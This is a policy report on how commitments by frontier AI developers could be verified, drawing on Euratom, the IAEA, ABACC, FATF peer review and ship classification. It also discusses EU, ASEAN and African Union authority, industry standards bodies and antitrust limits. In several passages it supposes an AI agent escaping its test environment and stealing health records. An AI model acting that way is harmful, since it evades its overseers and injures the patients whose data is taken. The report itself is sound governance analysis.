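| Report serious incidents | Partly; the developer's logs can confirm a report but may not reveal what it left out | The AI Office, or investigators with access to the logs |
| Protect model weights | Against ordinary criminals, but not against the most capable states | Private auditors, with help from security agencies |
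| Keep declared training below a limit | Roughly, if the developer cooperates | Inspectors with access to the site |
| Train nothing in secret | No | It would take chip tracking across regions, backed by national intelligence |

Limits on declared training are probably the easiest of the weaker rows to improve, because monitoring devices could be fitted to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having world-class experts try to defeat the devices before mass production. Money for this has been scarce. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on one leading design, less than a twentieth of UK AISI's current annual spending.

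## Has inspection through regional and intermediate bodies worked in other fields?

No intermediate body has yet caught a frontier developer hiding something, so the best evidence of whether such bodies work comes from fields where they have inspected for decades. Supporters say it shows that a regional or private layer makes inspection more credible, because its inspectors know the sites, can visit often and give a second opinion. Critics say it shows that the extra layer weakens inspection, because members are lenient with one another and the stricter global inspector then does less.

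Adding a regional body can raise or lower the share of violations caught, depending partly on how the other inspectors respond. Suppose a global agency alone would catch 70% of violations and a regional body would independently catch 50%. Together they would catch 85% (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). But if the global agency cuts its visits until it would catch only 30% by itself, the two together would catch 65% (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), which is less than the global agency's original 70%.

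### Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections that an agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Western Europe had a regional system before the global Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had taken effect in 1958.

In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2025), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains how the system began. In the 1950s the United States was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it would sell to Europeans only if they used the material for civilian purposes and could trace it. Some governments also saw the safeguards as a way to stop Germany from building a bomb.

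The Commission runs the inspections for Euratom and has unusually strong powers. Companies that handle nuclear material report to it directly, and their governments cannot intervene. Its inspectors may enter any place and see any data or person at any time, as far as the job requires. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order the inspection, and the president must decide within three days. The Commission may also punish a company with a warning, the loss of special benefits, outside administration or, at worst, the removal of its nuclear material.

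Much of the work is bookkeeping. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), each site is divided into areas where operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. For each area:

book inventory = last measured inventory + receipts − shipments and other losses

material unaccounted for = the difference between the book inventory and a new measurement

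If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, its books should show 1,020 kg. If a new measurement gives 1,017 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be a measurement error or a theft, and inspectors judge which is more likely by comparing it with the instruments' expected error.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the same material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own system, but the Soviet Union objected that they would be inspecting themselves. An agreement that took effect in 1977 settled the dispute. The Commission collects companies' reports, keeps central accounts and reports to the IAEA every month. The IAEA must take account of how well Euratom's system works and also make its own measurements.

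The IAEA insists on reaching its own conclusions because it reports to the whole world, including states that distrust Europe. European inspectors' findings about European reactors would do little to reassure those states. Euratom also has a narrower purpose, which is to check that companies use nuclear material as they declared. Its inspectors are not allowed to inspect material that France, the only member with nuclear weapons, is processing or storing for defence.

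The IAEA and Euratom took years to divide the work sensibly. At first, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom to many sites, just to watch Euratom's inspectors. At more sensitive sites, joint teams duplicated each other's work. In 1992 the two organisations adopted the principle of "one job, one person". They now share laboratories and equipment, with quality controls meant to let each draw independent conclusions.

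Both systems had a serious weakness, because they mainly checked what states and companies had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which allows its inspectors to visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, in some cases at less than two hours' notice. The protocol has applied in the EU since 2004. Mildenstein writes that in this area Euratom is a "mere information broker" between the IAEA and the member states.

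One case shows how the two layers can help each other. In an EU country, IAEA inspectors using these wider powers found undeclared nuclear material that Euratom's accounts had missed. The operator had recorded it as used up, discarded or moved to waste, but it was still on the site, badly stored. The IAEA took no enforcement measures. It can't punish a company directly, but the Commission can, and it issued a warning in 2021.

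By then the Commission had imposed at least nine such sanctions since 1990. Eight were warnings, and the other placed a German fuel company under administration. Mildenstein concludes that the system has greatly increased trust among member states. She works for the institution she is judging, but the legal powers and the sanctions are documented. It is harder to say how well Euratom would do against a state determined to cheat. Most of its members were allies of the United States and had little reason to build a bomb, so the fact that none has been caught building one is weak evidence of the inspectors' ability.

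### Two rivals inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil are a harder test, because each suspected the other. In the 1970s both had military governments that sped up their nuclear programmes, and neither had ruled out building a weapon. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces the easing of this suspicion to cautious technical cooperation that engineers and diplomats began in 1974. After both countries returned to elected government in the mid-1980s, a joint working group met every month to devise a common accounting system for nuclear material.

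The presidents announced that system in November 1990, and reciprocal inspections began, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both congresses ratified the agreement, which gave it the force of law in each country (ABACC, 2004).

ABACC sends Argentine experts to inspect Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian experts to inspect Argentine ones. The inspectors usually work in their own country's nuclear sector and join ABACC only for inspections, so they understand the plants they visit, sometimes better than a global inspector would. ABACC has no laboratory, so Argentine laboratories may analyse Brazilian samples and vice versa. In 2020 it carried out 114 inspections and another 70 visits to check facility designs. It costs about $5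 million a year to run, half of what the American government's AI testing centre receives.

Argentina and Brazil accepted ABACC mainly because it treated them equally. They split its budget, hold two seats each on the commission that oversees it, and give each other the same access. Both had long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they regarded as discriminatory because it let five states keep their weapons. An inspection system they ran themselves was easier to defend at home. ABACC's planning directors told Dunlap that it was possible because the two countries had compatible technical systems, trusted each other politically and militarily, and were willing to accept strict inspection. They added that many governments find it easier to declare their region free of nuclear weapons than to admit inspectors.

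On 13 December 1991, the day after their bilateral agreement took effect, Argentina and Brazil also signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in Vienna. It requires the IAEA to take ABACC's findings into account, which Marzo (2025) says made the agreement easier to approve. But ABACC and the IAEA are supposed to reach independent conclusions, according to a presentation by Sandia National Laboratories. NTI, an American non-profit, says the IAEA would refer the case to the UN Security Council if either country broke the rules.

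Critics object that ABACC has become a reason to avoid stricter inspection. Brazil has argued that it need not sign the Additional Protocol, partly because mutual inspection already provides extra assurance. In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 46 countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, seemed to accept this. It agreed that members could sell sensitive technology to a country that had not signed the protocol if that country belonged to an IAEA-approved regional arrangement. The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national policies, describes this as recognition that the four-party agreement gives guarantees politically equivalent to the protocol's.

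Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich argue in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that this reading goes too far. The group accepted regional arrangements only "pending" an Additional Protocol, and it relied on ABACC's long record without problems. Goorevich chaired the group's consultative body when the article appeared in 2012, so he was well placed to know what the members meant. Under the four-party agreement, the IAEA cannot look for undeclared sites except in special circumstances. It could therefore conclude that Argentina and Brazil had kept their declared material in peaceful use, but not that they had no undeclared material.

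This limit is common. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use in 2024, but in another 92 it could vouch only for declared material. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has praised ABACC as a technical solution to a political problem, but has encouraged Argentina and Brazil to conclude Additional Protocols.

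Whether ABACC added or diluted credibility depends on what the alternative was at the time. In 1991 it was probably much weaker inspection, and ABACC gave Brazil and Argentina, which were suspicious of each other, a way to check each other. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) calls ABACC's role in building confidence indispensable. Later, when the alternative was an IAEA with wider powers, Brazil could cite ABACC as a reason to refuse those powers. Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine will also test ABACC, because inspectors will have to account for fuel that the navy wants to keep secret.

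### Peer review of money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for stopping criminals and terrorists from moving money. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies modelled on it extend its reach to more than 200 jurisdictions. Moneyval, for example, covers many European countries that do not belong to the FATF. Governments make a political commitment, not a treaty commitment, to apply the standards and let their peers judge the results.

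In an evaluation, officials from several other members read a country's laws, then visit the country, usually for about two weeks, to interview police, supervisors and bankers. They rate the country against 40 recommendations, which mostly concern its laws, and against 11 measures of whether those laws work. All the members of the regional body then debate the draft report. If the results are poor, the FATF may put the country on its public "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, a step regional bodies cannot take themselves.

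The FATF's grey list works because banks and investors respond to it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that listing reduces the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. By the FATF's own count in 2022, countries had satisfactorily implemented 76% of its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012.

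There is much less evidence that criminals find it harder to launder money. The FATF admitted in the same report that many countries were not applying their new laws effectively. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, who study financial crime, found in 2018 very little real evaluation of whether the controls achieved their goals. Peer reviewers can read a statute more easily than they can measure hidden money, so governments have an incentive to pass laws and do little to enforce them.

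Reviews also vary in rigour, because regional bodies differ in money and expertise, and an official who writes a harsh report may soon face reviewers from the country it criticised. The FATF therefore has outsiders review draft reports from every region, and it can delay publication of any with serious flaws. Differences in power between countries are harder for it to correct. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, yet the FATF has never put the country on its grey list. Even if it did, investors would find it hard to avoid the American financial system.

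A board that reviewed governments' supervision of AI would face the same difficulties as the Financial Stability Board does in reviewing financial supervision. It could more easily check whether a country had passed a law on AI incidents than whether developers were reporting those incidents. Poor reviews would also do the least harm to the United States and China, whose supervision matters most.

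### Ship inspectors paid by shipowners

Ship classification societies are private organisations that set technical standards for ships and check whether ships meet them. Under international conventions, the state where a ship is registered (its flag state) is responsible for inspecting it but may delegate the work to a society. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Insurers and charterers usually refuse a ship without a society's certificate, which gives the societies great influence over owners, although an owner who dislikes one society's demands may look for another.

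The wreck of the tanker *Erika* exposed the weakness of this system. The ship was 24 years old, registered in Malta and badly corroded. In 1998 its owner had moved it from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. RINA had recently renewed the ship's certificate when the *Erika* broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999, and about 20,000 tonnes of heavy oil polluted some 400 km of French coast. In 2008 a French court found that RINA had renewed the certificate after an inadequate inspection and under commercial pressure. France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction in 2012, along with those of the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, which had chartered it.

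The European Union kept the private societies but began to inspect them. A society that wants to work for EU flag states needs the Union's recognition, and the Commission must assess each recognised society at least every two years. The European Maritime Safety Agency, which the EU founded in 2002, carries out the inspections. The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its relevant turnover or withdraw its recognition. When an owner changes society, the old society must give the new one the ship's full history, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has made overdue repairs.

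The EU also made its members inspect risky foreign ships more thoroughly in port, and it banned single-hulled tankers in stages. Worldwide, large oil spills from tankers fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two a year in the 2010s. Better oversight of the societies can explain only part of this decline, because spills had been falling since the 1970s and several things changed at once.

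Auditors of frontier developers could adopt the rule on changing societies almost unchanged. If a company replaced a strict auditor, the old auditor would have to pass its file to the new one, including every fault the company had not yet corrected. The known terms of the White House accord include no such rule. Adding one would cost little and would give companies less reason to shop around for a lenient auditor.

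### Foreign companies and foreign ships

Euratom and ABACC inspect sites on their members' territory, where local courts and police can act if a company obstructs them. A European AI inspectorate would be in a different position, because only one of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Mistral, has its headquarters in the EU. The Brazilian-Argentine bargain of mutual inspection would not transfer to Europe and the United States either, because Europe has few frontier developers that American inspectors would want to see in return. The United States and China are more evenly matched, but they have nothing like the decade of technical cooperation that came before ABACC.

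Port inspection is a closer parallel. A French port official has no authority over a Maltese shipyard, but can detain a Maltese ship in Le Havre. Likewise, the Commission can demand access to an American model because its provider sells it in Europe. But this power is limited. In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige*, registered in the Bahamas, was carrying oil from the Baltic past Spain when its hull failed, and it sank and spilled about 63,000 tonnes. Spain could not have inspected it in port because it was only passing by. The Commission has the same problem with models that developers keep off the European market.

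The history of Euratom suggests that control over supply is another source of power. Europeans accepted inspection partly because they needed American nuclear material, and frontier developers similarly need advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify how well each state regulates frontier AI. States without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

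The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield reports that each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The United States designs most of the chips and is home to most frontier developers. It could use access to chips to make other countries accept inspection, as it did with nuclear fuel in the 1950s, but other countries would struggle to do the same to the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control essential steps in making the chips, both depend on the United States for their security.

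### Counting chips and judging capabilities

Nuclear inspectors have an agreed unit that links quantity to danger. Euratom uses the "effective kilogram". For plutonium it equals the weight, while for uranium enriched to 1% or more:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

Enrichment is the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. By this formula, 100 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, a typical level for power stations, counts as 0.16 effective kilograms. The same weight enriched to 90%, a level suitable for a bomb, counts as 81. This lets inspectors concentrate on the material most suitable for weapons.

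The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of operations in a training run. Operations can be counted in principle, and Belfield argues that the huge, expensive and visible infrastructure behind frontier models makes the nuclear comparison more appealing. He assumes that capability will continue to depend mainly on computing power, and acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his case. A kilogram of plutonium stays equally dangerous over time, but developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. So a threshold for AI would need regular revision, and a model just below it could still be dangerous.

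Nuclear material accounting detects theft because the stolen material is missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft. Similar accounting could help inspectors find diverted chips, but it could not show that a company had kept its promise to protect its weights.

The EU's defence exemption would also matter more for AI than for nuclear material, because a model can be copied and a fuel rod can't. A developer can sell a model to European businesses and give its own government a modified copy, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

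### What the IAEA's methods offer

Some nuclear methods can still be useful for AI despite the lack of a unit of danger. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. She considers how hard each tool would be to build, whether it needs several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

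The IAEA evaluates each state roughly once a year. It compares the state's reports with inspectors' findings and other sources, such as scientific papers and trade data. To go undetected, a false report has to agree with evidence that the state does not control. Krawec discusses three tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Her rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information on nuclear programmes | A public database of model releases, research, leaks and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
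| Voluntary reports beyond what the law requires | Extra disclosures by developers, such as computing power used and known cases of misuse | Medium, because developers already publish some of this but would have to agree to more |
| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs a central body that can demand it |

The IAEA's database suggests that the first tool might take little routine labour. Software collects new items twice a day and labels them by country and subject, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the results. A similar database for AI might reveal that a company had received far more chips than its declared projects needed, but it could not establish what the company did with them.

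The easiest tools rely on what developers and others choose to make public, so they are weakest against a company that keeps secrets well. The hardware list would be more useful, and Krawec's low rating may be too pessimistic for Europe. The Commission could plausibly ask in its information requests which data centres a provider used, at least for models on sale in the EU.

An AI inspectorate the size of the AI Office's safety team would have less time for inspections than the IAEA, but far fewer organisations to inspect. In 2023 the IAEA's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If all 38 people on the AI Office's team did nothing but inspect for 220 working days a year, they would manage about 8,400 days. Belfield thinks a regime could focus on five to ten companies. But nuclear inspectors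 often return to a reactor whose design has not changed for decades, while an AI developer may have replaced its model by the next visit.

### Which conditions AI meets

The four cases suggest six conditions under which an intermediate body adds something to verification, though no case met all six from the start.

| Condition | Where it made a difference | Does AI meet it at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
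| Inspectors can measure what matters | Nuclear accounting; its absence weakens money-laundering reviews | Partly; they can count chips but have no unit for dangerous capabilities |
| Members have legal power over the sites | Euratom and ABACC | Mostly not, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese |
| Failing an inspection costs something valuable | Fuel for Euratom, capital for grey-listed countries, port access for ships | Partly; companies want European customers, but the United States has little to lose |
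| Someone checks the inspector's work | The IAEA for Euratom and ABACC; the EU for classification societies | Barely; AI safety institutes compare test methods but do not review each other's verdicts |
| Inspectors may look for undeclared activity | The Additional Protocol, after Iraq | No, except for what an official can learn from whistleblowers and public sources |
| Members accept the scrutiny they impose | ABACC | No; the United States and China have agreed only to talk and exchange warnings |

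Governments could arrange checks on the inspector sooner than they could meet the other conditions. If the Commission or UK AISI tested a model, another institute with access could repeat a sample of the tests and publish its own conclusion. This would also guard against the dilution that critics fear, as long as the second institute did not adopt the first one's results to save money. The IAEA and Euratom took until 1992 to find an arrangement that avoided most duplication and still let each reach its own conclusion.

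Lacking the power to look for undeclared activity is a more serious weakness. ABACC and Euratom could build confidence for years without much of this power because their members mostly wanted to show that they were complying. A developer or state that had promised to stop training a dangerous model might not want to show this. If governments create an AI inspectorate that can examine only declared work, its founding agreement should state that it does not replace wider inspection and set a date for reviewing its powers. Argentina and Brazil set no such date, and 20 years after they founded ABACC, neither had signed the Additional Protocol.

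## Who can speak for states and for developers?

Argentina and Brazil gave ABACC its powers in an agreement that both congresses ratified, so nobody disputes that it acts for them. Among the regional organisations working on AI, only the European Union has comparable written authority from its members. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models. But that authority covers companies, and no member state is known to have asked the Commission to check what its own government does with AI.

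### What the EU can sign for its members

The EU's power to make treaties partly follows from its power to make laws. If an international agreement could affect the Union's common rules or alter their scope, only the Union may conclude it, a power lawyers call exclusive external competence. Otherwise a member state could make a promise abroad that contradicted a law all 27 members had to apply at home.

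The EU has used this power for a treaty on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that includes every EU member. EU ministers reasoned in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) that the treaty largely coincides with the AI Act and other EU law, so "only the Union should become a party". The Council of Europe confirms that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026.

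National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The ministers therefore instructed the Commission not to discuss AI used to protect national security, or take any position on it, when the treaty's parties meet. Each member state may also send a representative to accompany the Commission.

If the leading powers agreed to limit the size of training runs, the EU could probably accept the limit for companies that sell models in Europe, but only France could promise that the French defence ministry would respect it. The ministers also decided that the EU and its members should work out case by case who may sign future AI agreements, so a negotiating partner can't be sure in advance who will speak for Europe.

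The EU's voting weight is unsettled. It wants 27 votes at meetings of the treaty's parties, one for each member state. If all 21 signatories ratified and the others had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, or 57%, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. Other parties therefore have a reason to object, and they can block the idea because the meetings' rules must be adopted by consensus. If the EU doesn't get its 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that member states join the treaty alongside the EU.

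### A treaty with reports but no inspectors

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI, but its monitoring is light. Each party must appoint its own independent overseer and report on what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically (Council of Europe, 2024). A Conference of the Parties discusses problems, recommends how to interpret the text and helps settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. An amendment to add inspections would need every party's acceptance.

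The convention also leaves out much of what frontier safety commitments cover. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run would therefore normally fall outside the convention, though it might cover a test in which an agent escaped its test environment and stole health records.

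One clause requires parties to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research and in private companies. This duty applies even to unreleased systems. It could give governments a legal basis for warning one another about an escaped agent, though "as appropriate" leaves them a lot of discretion.

Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from a Berlin think tank, concludes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably make the convention less effective, but that the compromises made it accessible to more countries.

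The convention will not enter into force until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention.

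The EU's decision to join alone has made it harder for the convention to take effect. The EU's 27 members all belong to the Council of Europe, but they will not ratify separately, and the EU's ratification does not count as a member state's. The three required member-state ratifications must therefore come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. If four more signatories, including three of those states, ratified by the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The first national reports would not be due until April 2029.

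Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain the delay. A government gets credit for supporting human rights as soon as it signs, but ratifying may require new laws and exposes it to the expectations that the Conference of the Parties will develop. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but has so far served mostly as a signal. Signing still legally obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it ratifies.

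### ASEAN

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has limited authority over its 11 members. Its charter requires them to make decisions by consultation and consensus and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN can make agreements in its own name, but when its members intend to be bound, they usually each sign.

ASEAN's AI rules are voluntary guides. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), called the first guide a regional baseline that balances AI's economic benefits against its risks. Digital ministers approved an expanded guide and a Responsible AI Roadmap in January 2025.

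On 26 October 2025, ASEAN (2025) adopted a declaration creating an AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI Safe. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network will pool expertise, guide policy and promote good practice to support ASEAN's existing committees. Its secretariat, to be based in Kuala Lumpur, will help members build skills, prepare regulation and develop safeguards (Free Malaysia Today, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL*, 2026). None of these tasks requires a right to inspect anyone, and no member is known to have delegated verification to the network.

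A new Malaysian AI Safety Institute will assess AI systems and try to break their safeguards, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. The government wants Malaysia to become a regional hub for AI safety, so the institute might one day test models for neighbouring countries.

ASEAN's members have different priorities. Singapore, which will follow the Philippines as chair, has plans for shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). In November Malaysia called for closer ASEAN-China cooperation on AI governance and safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Singapore is the only ASEAN member to have endorsed the Call for Control. These positions are compatible,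 but they don't yet amount to a common policy on frontier models.

### The African Union and Smart Africa

The African Union (AU) has 55 members. Its Executive Council, made up of government ministers, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy is mostly about development. It encourages governments to invest in skills, data and computing power and to write their own AI rules, but it does not set up an AI inspectorate.

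The AU could create one by treaty, but its members would have to ratify the treaty individually. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data needed only 15 ratifications, but took from June 2014 to June 2023 to come into force.

Smart Africa is a Rwanda-based alliance of African governments, separate from the AU, that promotes digital development. It has set up an AI council to coordinate work across the continent. The alliance can move faster than the AU because it does not need every African state to take part, but it cannot make law for its members. No African government is known to have delegated verification of frontier AI to either organisation.

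The treaties that ban nuclear weapons from South-East Asia and Africa let a member that suspects another of cheating trigger an inspection, and both regions rely on the IAEA for inspectors. AI has no equivalent agency, but a region could still write the right to inspect into an agreement and borrow testers from an institute elsewhere.

### A channel for countries without an institute

*Want AI you can trust?*, an article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes the case for regional networks. It argues that governments have produced plenty of principles but too few institutions that can test systems, share information and coordinate a response. A few countries build and evaluate most of the influential models, and their tests often miss how a model behaves in other languages and societies. A regional network could learn how models behave in its region and contribute that knowledge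 to shared international standards. It could also bring test methods and incident reports to countries that cannot afford an institute.

Such a network would also save a lot of negotiation. ASEAN's 11 members would need 55 agreements if each made its own testing agreement with five developers, but only 16 if the network made one with each developer and one with each member. A developer worried about leaks would have only one set of security arrangements to check.

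The Atlantic Council cites Smart Africa's AI council as an example but mentions no model that the AI council has tested, so the argument is about what regional networks could do. The think tank argues more for coordination than for verification. It wants institutes to compare methods and describe incidents in the same terms, and says this technical work can begin before governments reach political agreement.

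Critics can object that most regions have no frontier developer to inspect. None of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments is based in South-East Asia or Africa. An ASEAN promise not to train dangerous models would require its members to give up little today, so the United States and China would offer little in return.

Malaysia, though, has become one of Asia's main places to build data centres, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run could rent chips there. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips. ASEAN has adopted a guide to data centres, but it is about sustainability. If members pooled their permit records and let the network's staff count chips, ASEAN could give the two powers information they need, even if it never has a frontier developer.

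Disagreement among members is a harder problem. The president of the European Commission endorsed the Call for Control, but the leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states have. A body that speaks only when all its members agree may be silent during a crisis, but if it speaks without their agreement, the other side will discount what it says.

The power to bind members matters because a negotiating partner wants something in return for what it gives. OpenAI might agree to send ASEAN early warnings if recipients kept the technical details secret. ASEAN's secretariat could sign that agreement, but it couldn't punish a member that leaked the details. OpenAI would then have good reason to deal separately with the governments it trusted.

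### Who speaks for developers?

An industry association gets its authority from its members. It can require them to follow its rules and expel those that don't, but it has no power over a company that never joined.

An industry body may not be able to speak for a developer just because the developer is a member. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but ETV Bharat reports that Meta does not want any single body, public or private, to govern AI safety. The Forum therefore cannot offer a government a common standard on Meta's behalf without Meta's agreement.

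In July TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, presumably counting only American ones. Musk does not oppose common rules in principle. He called Hassabis's proposed standards body "a good starting point for discussions", and his company SpaceX later agreed to coordinate through the Forum as a signatory of the White House accord.

Chinese developers have their own safety commitments, which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to frontier models from every country, but he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit theirs. His proposed ban on untested models in the American market would not affect a company that earns its money elsewhere.

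Outsiders can also weaken members' commitments. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each held a model back for 30 days of testing and Meta did not, Meta would gain 30 days on all of them. The members would then face pressure to shorten the test or leave.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks international standards for banks and against money laundering worked because ignoring them brought penalties, TechCentral reports. Under voluntary compliance, he says, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He also warns that a process limited to the companies could let governments look as if they were acting when they were not.

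The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will face these problems when it opens. Its founders have asked Sriram Krishnan, the former White House adviser who ruled out an "FDA for AI", about becoming its chief executive. He might help win the US government's support, but his appointment would do little to persuade the Chinese government or the EU that the authority was independent.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

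Competition law forbids many agreements among rivals because customers are usually worse off when companies stop competing. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a test is fairly safe legally because each company still decides what to release and when, but a joint delay is riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy.

A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors could not justify a restriction by claiming that competition itself was bad for safety. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint pause on the grounds that a race was dangerous.

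Companies have used standards bodies to shut out competitors. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit in one such case. Steel companies had packed a standards association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. A frontier standards authority controlled by three developers would invite suspicion that it was doing the same if its tests were unusually hard for open models or small companies to pass.

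European law raises a different difficulty. The Commission's guidelines treat a standards agreement as normally harmless if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is on fair terms and companies do not have to comply. The last condition is a problem because a verifier needs a standard that companies must follow. A binding agreement can still be lawful, but the companies would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm and that they could not get those benefits in a less restrictive way.

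Companies can use a shared minimum standard to avoid competing with one another. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. If developers agreed on a minimum level of safety testing, they would need to leave every company free to exceed it.

A government can remove most of the antitrust risk by writing the standard into law, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not making a deal with its rivals. Otherwise, the companies could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which would state whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. The letter would not bind European authorities or stop private lawsuits, but it would show how far a private body could go without the exemption that Amodei wants.

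### Where the right to judge comes from

A body's legitimacy may come from its members' consent, fair procedure, expertise or results. Each of these persuades different people.

Consent is the most direct basis for speaking on others' behalf, but it only covers those who gave it. The 27 EU governments accepted the Commission's power over AI companies. American developers accepted it only in the sense that they chose to sell in Europe, and the US government never accepted it. The three founders of the Standards Authority can likewise agree to accept its verdicts, but not on behalf of the Australian patients whose records an agent might steal.

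People who had no say in creating a body may still accept its authority if its procedures are fair, because they can see how it reaches decisions and can challenge them. The Commission does well on this test because companies may reply to its findings and appeal to a court. The Council of Europe's convention does less well. GPPi found that people outside government had a limited role in the negotiations, that China was absent and that the participating countries were mostly like-minded. China could still apply to join after the convention takes effect, but any existing party could block it.

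Expertise carries weight on questions of fact. UK AISI can show that a safeguard failed, and a developer could not reasonably dismiss that finding because nobody had elected the testers. But expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on who would benefit from a model and who would be harmed. A testing institute can report that a model raises the chance of a successful cyberattack, but it has no special authority to decide that hospitals in Nairobi should bear that risk.

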